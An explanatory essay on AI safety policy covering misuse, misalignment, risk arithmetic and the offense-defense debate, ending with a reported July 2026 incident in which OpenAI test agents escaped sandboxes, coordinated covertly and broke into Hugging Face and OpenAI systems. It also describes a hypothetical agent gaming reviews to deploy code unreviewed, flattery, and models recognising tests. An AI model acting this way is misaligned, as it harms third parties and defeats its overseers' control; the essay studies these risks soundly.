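# Misuse and misalignment of transformative AI, and why safety policy is part of AI governance

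## Background: transformative AI, misuse, misalignment and safety policy

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It would raise the stakes of two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Safety policy is the set of laws, official rules and company commitments meant to prevent or limit severe harm from either. It is part of AI governance, which includes all the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. People disagree about how much of the rest of AI governance depends on safety policy.

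### A technology defined by its effects

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016). Holden Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. His rough definition was a comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three tests, any of which is enough. The first is whether AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size. The second is whether AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.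 The third is whether surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology becomes the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and called any confident forecast indefensible.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects rather than its abilities because he wanted to know how many people a development would affect, and how much. The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system might fall well short of AGI and still be transformative. Karnofsky's example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It could speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were poor at many other tasks.

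AGI can also arrive before transformative AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, an economics paper of September 2026, cites evidence that present models already count as AGI, but calls their economic impact disappointing outside a few uses. On that reading, this has already happened. Confusingly, the paper defines transformative AI by ability, as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, so a system could meet the definition before it had changed any workplace.

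Karnofsky's former organisation has kept the larger meaning. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant an extreme change, much larger than what people commonly mean by a "4th industrial revolution". The funder, now Coefficient Giving, renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI in its *AI Program Update* (2025).

Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, people may be able to recognise it only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy. Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI makes this point in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 101 definitions of advanced AI. This makes the term a poor trigger for a law. Karnofsky's tests about scientists and jobs reduce the problem, since someone could in principle check them beforehand. But measurable proxies written into law become outdated. Maas notes that in the 1990s the United States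 set an export-control threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, then had to update it six times within a decade.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the term "transformative AI" too vague and split it into three grades, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI, the middle grade, would alter most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Only radically transformative AI would change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural and industrial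 revolutions did, so Karnofsky's term corresponds only to this highest grade.

The scheme is generous because it grades AI by its potential, and it is hard to show that a technology lacks potential. It is still useful for policy, because AI could cause severe and lasting harm before it reaches the highest grade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance and drone swarms could reach the narrow grade without any further technical advance. They also left open whether the lower grades come first. Nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to any broader transformation, and AI might conceivably reach the highest grade without first going through milder stages that would serve as a warning.

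### AI and the economy in December 2026

AI's abilities have run well ahead of its visible effects on the economy, which do not yet resemble an industrial revolution. Models now write software and work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. But it also finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, that the effects on the labour market are small and somewhat mixed, and that the recent rise in productivity growth comes mostly from causes older than generative AI. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building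 data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom that came with it. Those figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and he sees only "debatable and not large" signs of gains from using it.

Researchers disagree about how much this counts against the prospect. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the missing effects equally consistent with slow adoption and with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms must invest for years in new skills and processes before a general-purpose technology shows up in the statistics. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model of how firms form to offer a different explanation. People have different strengths and gaps, so a team can cover for its members, whereas copies of one AI model largely share the same gaps.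 A human team can therefore outcompete an AI that is more competent than any member of the team. Neither account predicts when the effects might appear. In any case, GDP is a poor guide to the dangers of misuse and misalignment, since one capable model in the wrong hands could do severe harm while most workplaces carry on as before.

### Who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) groups risks by what drives the harm, and above all by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedy depends on this. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes an outage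 because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any single one would not have prevented the harm.

A scam call is an everyday case of misuse. Someone uses an AI tool to clone a young man's voice, then calls his grandmother and asks for money. The tool does what its user tells it to do, so making it more obedient would only help the scammer. Safeguards help because they keep a model from doing harm or assisting people who want to do harm. They include refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring.

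In an example of misalignment, a student asks a chatbot to judge an argument and mentions liking it, and the chatbot praises the argument. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, a model's verdict agreed with the user's stated view 80 percent of the time. The student did nothing wrong, and the developer wanted an honest assessment. The error came from the model, which had probably learned in training that people give better ratings to answers they agree with. Checking the student's account would not help. The developer has to change the training or catch the behaviour before it does damage.

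"Adversary" is a strong word for a system that flatters, and "knowingly" is also used loosely. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment whenever its cause lies in the system or its training, even if the model could not state that cause. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told where they are, the harm is a mistake, because its cause lies outside the system.

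Two sources of misalignment are specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, the developer rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to deliver it. In goal misgeneralisation, the training fits more than one goal, and the system learns one that produces unintended behaviour in new situations. In one hypothetical example, a coding agent is rewarded when programmers accept its changes, so it learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. As its developers come to trust it, they give it wider permissions and watch it less. Eventually it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The most extreme scenarios of this kind involve loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

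DeepMind's definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent. This limitation matters for policy because it leaves out harm that a developer causes with its own model, or that a government causes with the developer's approval. The broader definition, deliberate harm by any person or group with the help of AI, covers both. DeepMind acknowledges that the four areas also overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), and that would be both misuse and misalignment.

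Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual rollout, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They set structural risks aside because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply. This is a sensible division of labour for a company, and it leaves structural risks to governments.

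A second scheme comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to a first edition of January 2025. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises evidence on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is close to DeepMind's misuse. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so they overlap with both mistakes and misalignment. Systemic risks, which include disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices, are closest to structural risks. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different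 sense, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

### Five deployment settings

The measures available against misuse or misalignment depend on the deployment setting, meaning where a model runs and who can access it. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may run in several settings at once.

| Setting | Who can reach the model | Who can still intervene |
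|---|---|---|
| Inside its developer | Staff and the developer's own software | The developer, which can stop, retrain or delete the model; outsiders only if they learn of the problem |
| With selected users | People and organisations that the developer has vetted | The developer, which can monitor use and withdraw access |
| With the public | Almost anyone with an account | The developer, which can filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the model; courts and regulators where the law lets them compel it |
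| As open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Nobody can recall the copies; police can pursue those who misuse them, and likely targets can strengthen their defences |
| In a state's hands | Officials, armed forces or intelligence agencies | The state's own chain of command, courts and legislature; the developer only as far as its contract and technical access allow |

Open-weight models differ from other models because developers cannot undo their release. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards from such models more easily and run them where no one is monitoring. A thief who copies the weights from a company's servers has something very like an open-weight model, so Shah and colleagues treat the security of weights as a defence against misuse in its own right.

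The settings at the top and bottom of the table are the hardest for outsiders to observe. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) complained that the first government initiatives on frontier AI often left out military systems and systems still in research and development. A rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale will miss anything that happens before the sale or in an army that never buys on the public market.

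### Safety policy and the rest of AI governance

Most AI governance has purposes other than preventing severe harm. Governments also make rules about AI to promote competitive markets, secure trade and decent work, and to protect people's rights. AI governance also extends beyond governments, and the definitions that LawAI collects cover norms, politics and many kinds of institutions, including the internal procedures of AI companies. Safety policy is the part of AI governance that aims to prevent severe harm from misuse and misalignment. It ranges from statutes, such as those in California, New York and the European Union, to promises that a company makes about its own models.

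To call safety policy an integral part of AI governance is to claim that governance cannot achieve its other aims without addressing severe misuse and misalignment. This is a stronger claim than saying that safety is worth having.

There are reasons to take the claim seriously. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which would also reduce the economic benefits. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that present harms such as discrimination often have similar mechanisms and solutions to the emerging extreme risks, so work on one helps with the other. Shah and colleagues, who work at an AI developer, say that technical safety work needs governance too, because competition could otherwise drive companies to cut corners. But these arguments concern what is likely, and none establishes a necessary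 condition. An economy can absorb a good deal of mistrust, and solutions that are often similar may sometimes differ.

Open-weight models bring research and commercial benefits, particularly to people and firms with fewer resources, and restricting their release for safety reasons would take some of those benefits away. Policymakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

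The claim that safety policy is part of AI governance would be wrong if governments could protect jobs, rights and competition well enough while leaving severe misuse to ordinary criminal law and misalignment to engineers. It would need to be narrowed if safety rules harmed jobs, rights and competition more than they protected them.

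## How greater capability raises both risks, and who disputes it

The common argument is that greater AI capability makes both severe misuse and misalignment more dangerous, in different ways. Its best-known critics agree that AI will become far more capable but deny that the danger must grow with it. How much the two dangers grow partly determines whether governments can leave severe misuse to criminal law and misalignment to engineers.

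### Misuse: more people who could succeed

Severe harm, such as spreading a disease or shutting down a hospital's computers, usually takes both intent and skill. Most people who want to cause such harm do not know how, and most who know how would never do it. A capable model can supply some of the missing skill, an increase in ability that researchers call "uplift". Uplift enables more people to do great harm, and it lets those who were already able do more of it, for instance by attacking many targets at once.

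To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a model has 10 million users and that one in a million wants to cause a catastrophe. If each of these ten people has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one in a century. A better model that raised each person's chance to 5 percent would raise the expected number to 0.5 a year, or one every two years. Safeguards that prevented 95 percent of these successes would reduce it to 0.025 a year, or one every forty years.

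Even with those safeguards, the risk is two and a half times what it was before the model improved. The safeguards would have to stop 98 percent to restore the old level, or 99.8 percent if the better model also made each success ten times as harmful.

The result depends on every guess that goes into it. Ten million users is a low figure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week in early 2026. At the same rates, that would mean 35 catastrophes a year without safeguards and nearly two with them. No such catastrophe has happened, so at least one of the guesses must be far too high for the models people have had so far. The chance of success is especially hard to estimate, even for developers. In 2025, several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices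 develop biological weapons.

### Misalignment: more errors that nobody sees

A company might let a weak system draft emails and a strong one run its servers, so the strong system's errors would do more damage. The strong system would also do more of its work unsupervised, since watching every step would use up the time it was meant to save. Its work is harder to check, too. A manager who can spot a wrong date in an email may not find a subtle flaw in ten thousand lines of code.

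As a second illustration, suppose agents running on one model carry out 1 million tasks a day, and in one task per 100,000 the model departs from its developer's intentions in a way that does harm. That makes ten harmful deviations a day. If checks catch 99 percent of them, about 36 a year still get through. Most people would call a model with this error rate very reliable. How much the 36 matter depends on what the agents can access, since they could range from a deleted spreadsheet to a disabled safety system, which could kill people.

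Greater capability may improve some of these numbers, because a better model may misunderstand fewer instructions and check other models' work more reliably. But people give more work to systems they trust. If deviations become ten times rarer while the number of tasks grows tenfold, 36 deviations still go uncaught, probably in more important work. The total is just as sensitive to the quality of the checks. If they catch 90 percent of deviations instead of 99 percent, 365 go uncaught.

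Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore measure a low rate of deviation in the laboratory and find a higher rate in real use.

### Where the sums fail

Both examples treat events as independent, but copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances. Ten harmful deviations a day come to 3,650 a year. Suppose they all have a single cause, and the checks have a 99 percent chance of recognising it. All 3,650 deviations would then get through in one year out of 100, and none in the other years. The long-run average is still about 36 a year, but a rare year with 3,650 requires different preparation from a steady 36 every year. The 99 percent figure is also doubtful if the checker is another copy of the same model, since it may miss the first copy's mistakes.

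An attacker can respond to a blocked request by rephrasing it, opening another account or moving to a model that has no filter. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, someone who tries fourteen times is more likely than not to get through. A filter's success rate on single attempts is therefore a poor measure of how well it stops determined people. But repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker, so account checks and monitoring matter as well as refusals.

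Another weakness of the misuse example is that it raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 5 percent while holding everything else fixed, even though defenders of hospitals and laboratories can use better models too.

### How attack and defence grow together

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how a conflict changes when both sides invest more. They describe the balance of attack and defence with a function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Earlier writers often used a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker had to spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. With a function, the balance can change as the conflict grows, even if the two sides always spend equal amounts. In several cases, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to help attackers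 first and defenders later.

Their model of software flaws shows why. A program contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently and at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. The expected number of useful flaws is

min(A, N) × (1 − min(D, N) / N).

With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and zero with ten. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries stay usable. The attacker has almost nothing left to exploit once the defender has found nearly every flaw.

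A ground invasion can follow the same pattern. A small army defending a long front leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can hold the whole line. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully covering a point must defeat an attack there. Second, the defender must be able to fully cover every point with enough investment. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a poorly covered point. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

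Missile defence probably does not meet the condition of full cover. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping the missile it targets, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, or twenty out of a hundred, so more investment on both sides means more hits. The defender cannot solve this by launching many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, which is a large gap because it is far from clear that anyone could protect a whole population against every possible disease.

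For software, they found that automation could help either attackers or defenders in the short term. Better tools increase the effort on both sides, which at first helps the attacker. But if both sides use similar tools, they are likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Similarity between copies of an AI could therefore make hacking less dangerous, even though it makes misalignment more dangerous. In the long run, the outcome depends on whether defenders can find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

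The model also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find and on both sides having access to the tools. In practice, a school may run old software for years, and access can be unequal. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open AI models, in July 2026. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic in its defence and had to use Chinese ones instead, because the Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. In the model's terms, this restriction lowered D without changing A.

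History is only slightly reassuring. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technology seldom shifts the balance between offense and defense. One piece of evidence in the debate is that death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection seems right, because if attack became overwhelmingly easy, weak states might give in without a fight, and few people would die.

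### Misuse by states and whole societies

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin considers much larger actors than the ten malicious users in the first example, who are private individuals with accounts. He collects scenarios in which human decisions about transformative AI lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. He leaves out takeovers by AI systems, and rates each group of scenarios for plausibility and for severity, which is how likely the group is to end in existential catastrophe if it happens.

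| Group | How it could come about | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI speeds up weapons development, raises the stakes of rivalry between great powers or undermines nuclear deterrence | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarianism | One ideology gains permanent control through surveillance, persuasion or superior weapons | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Fragile infrastructure, unemployment, misinformation or cheap weapons wear society down | High | Low to moderate |
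| Non-anthropocentric disaster | The future looks acceptable to people but loses much of its value, for example because animals go on suffering | No rating | No rating |

Martin considers war the biggest threat, because it has a clear route to mass destruction and because new technologies have often done their worst damage in wars. He sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might make them more dangerous. Biological and cyber weapons come first, because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. Autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research come next. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit are further off.

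The ratings are weak evidence. Martin says they come from intuition and initial judgement, and in the survey of researchers he draws on, the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 out of 7. He also uses "misuse" broadly. In one of his misuse scenarios, companies compete for attention with AI entertainment and companionship until addiction breaks society down. Nobody in this scenario intends harm, so if misuse means deliberate harm, it is a structural risk instead.

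The scenarios are still useful because they cover things the arithmetic leaves out. A government at war may have its own models, so a developer's refusals and account checks would not stop it. A remedy for one risk can increase another. Surveillance strict enough to find every would-be terrorist with a dangerous model would also be useful to a totalitarian state, and in one of Martin's scenarios, emergency surveillance of this kind becomes permanent.

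### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case against the amplification argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expect AI to transform society as those did, over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that this will necessarily give it more power, because they think people can limit what AI systems are in a position to do.

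"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society will have time to adapt, because inventing a method, building a product and reorganising work around it are separate processes, and the last is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

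The economic evidence of 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, including the small effects that Furman and the Federal Reserve economists found. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) grants the point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noting that employment of radiologists was still rising. In the misalignment example, slow adoption would hold down the number of tasks and give people time to improve the checks. Slow adoption does much less to limit misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their May 2026 reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm, so their case on misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence.

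Narayanan and Kapoor would put most controls outside the model. A marketing email and a phishing email can look alike, and a model asked to write one may have no information that distinguishes the two. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraud written by either people or AI. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials. In the first example, such measures would lower the attacker's 5 percent chance of success whether or not the safeguards inside the model worked.

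Outside controls are also their main answer to misalignment. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. They expect organisations to try a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones, so a robot that robs a shop when its owner asks for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would not be put in charge of a factory.

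That filter works only if a system behaves the same way after its promotion as before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the model's internals and use other AI to help. They may be right, but Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good behaviour during a trial period weaker evidence than it used to be.

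Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would hit. The comparison supports research more than indifference, since astronomers kept watching the asteroid, and their essay makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

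It excludes military AI on the grounds that classified capabilities and the special dynamics of military competition need a separate analysis. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it leaves out the danger Martin ranks highest.

### Restriction and resilience

The two views lead to different policies. If the main danger is a superintelligent system, it makes sense to limit powerful AI to a few closely monitored organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would backfire. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would become more and more intrusive. Society would also come to rely on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one could affect everything built on it. Computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s.

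They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Most of the measures they list, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever view of AI is right. They admit that others, including support for open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

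Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what dangerous abilities will emerge, and that this justifies extraordinary government powers. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan define a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that restriction can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. But they concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and that AI could temporarily upset the balance in cybersecurity.

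A delay of a few months could still help a good deal. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that the dangerous period comes when attackers have new tools and defenders have not yet fixed most of the flaws. A delay that gives defenders early access would shorten that period, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release could help in this way. Hugging Face's experience shows how a restriction can lengthen that period if it excludes defenders who need the tools.

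Resilience is also difficult in practice because it requires money and coordination from many public bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record so far underwhelming. They respond that restriction will eventually fail, perhaps after one breakthrough that makes training cheaper, and that the damage will be greater if nobody has prepared.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the future will resemble the past. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. It still largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on policy, because it opposes slowing defenders down while adversaries advance. Thompson thinks the pattern could break if AI begins to build better AI. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that this happens by 2028.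 Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay of theirs from August 2026 that finds, on early evidence from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But their main argument does not depend on this finding. They hold that most limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where it could not remove them by improving its own design.

### Extinction as a measure of risk

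In September 2026, public debate turned to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts the estimate and reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable". The article objects to treating people inside the industry as the natural authorities on AI's dangers.

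Narayanan and Kapoor had made a more technical objection two years earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a probability needs some basis to justify a public policy. Insurers can use records of past accidents and astronomers can calculate asteroid risks from physics, but no past event resembles extinction by AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgements, which differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong records in forecasting.

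A good forecasting record also cannot show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which was better, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers throughout a career without anyone being able to prove it.

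This is a strong argument against basing a law on Hubinger's 10 percent. It also applies to the misuse example, where the share of users with murderous intent is a guess. It is weaker against the misalignment example, because a developer can sample a model's tasks, count the harmful deviations and plant known errors to see how many the checks catch. These measurements will be imperfect, especially if the model can recognise a test, but nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way.

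A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal rejects extinction as the standard. Its two authors come from debates about climate change and nuclear power and claim no special knowledge of AI. They discuss a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. Those warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so ruling out extinction would hardly reassure a government. The authors would rather study plausible catastrophes, especially those that people might cause with AI.

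The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan expresses a similar view in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Kaplan thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, yet he puts the risk of it wiping out humanity in the same category as the risk of aliens landing. He counts biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks. These are among the ways Martin expects AI to do harm, so Kaplan is closer to the amplification argument than his comparison with aliens suggests.

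### Misalignment in tests and in products

The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls misalignment incoherent. It argues that people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a biological weapon and to one that breaks instructions by hacking a website, and that humanity has no single will for a model to serve. The second point is a problem for anyone who hopes to align AI with human values in general. But the concept is largely coherent if alignment means doing what the developer intended. By that standard, the person who asks for the weapon is misusing the model, while the unauthorised hacking is misalignment.

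Its factual claim is more serious. The authors see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and say that every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. They compare these tests to test flights, in which engineers look for the point where a prototype fails. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

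The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this distinction, because the models did their damage during an internal test. The critics' argument about the remedy is stronger. According to the Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had confined the models in a poorly secured sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Those were failures of control outside the model, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor say control should be. They could keep their claim about deployment by counting a model as deployed once it can reach other people's computers, but deployment could then begin before any customer has seen the model.

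## A model under internal test: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. No customer was using the agents, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report, covers events from May to the clean-up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but OpenAI set the period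 they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for attacks. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone.

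OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents in early July. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal server that supplied software packages, and other agents found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Agents had also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others.

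The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and involved about 700 agents. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and collected credentials for the company's cloud and messaging services. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Activity then fell, partly because many of the agents' runs ended and partly because they had found little on the servers that helped them with the test. Other agents later attacked OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

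Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had found that its models were carrying it out. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and made this public on 21 July.

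### Signs in May and June

OpenAI had several earlier chances to see what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and later reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this in late May, but its significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
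| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package server and scanned the research network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Staff found the administrator access, took the server offline and made repairs; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

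The repairs wiped the message board as a side effect. Agents built a new one within a day or so of the restart.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes to work through a problem before acting. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these tests. The estimate is OpenAI's own and benefits from hindsight. Better detection would not have helped on 27 June, when people had found the message board and let the test continue.

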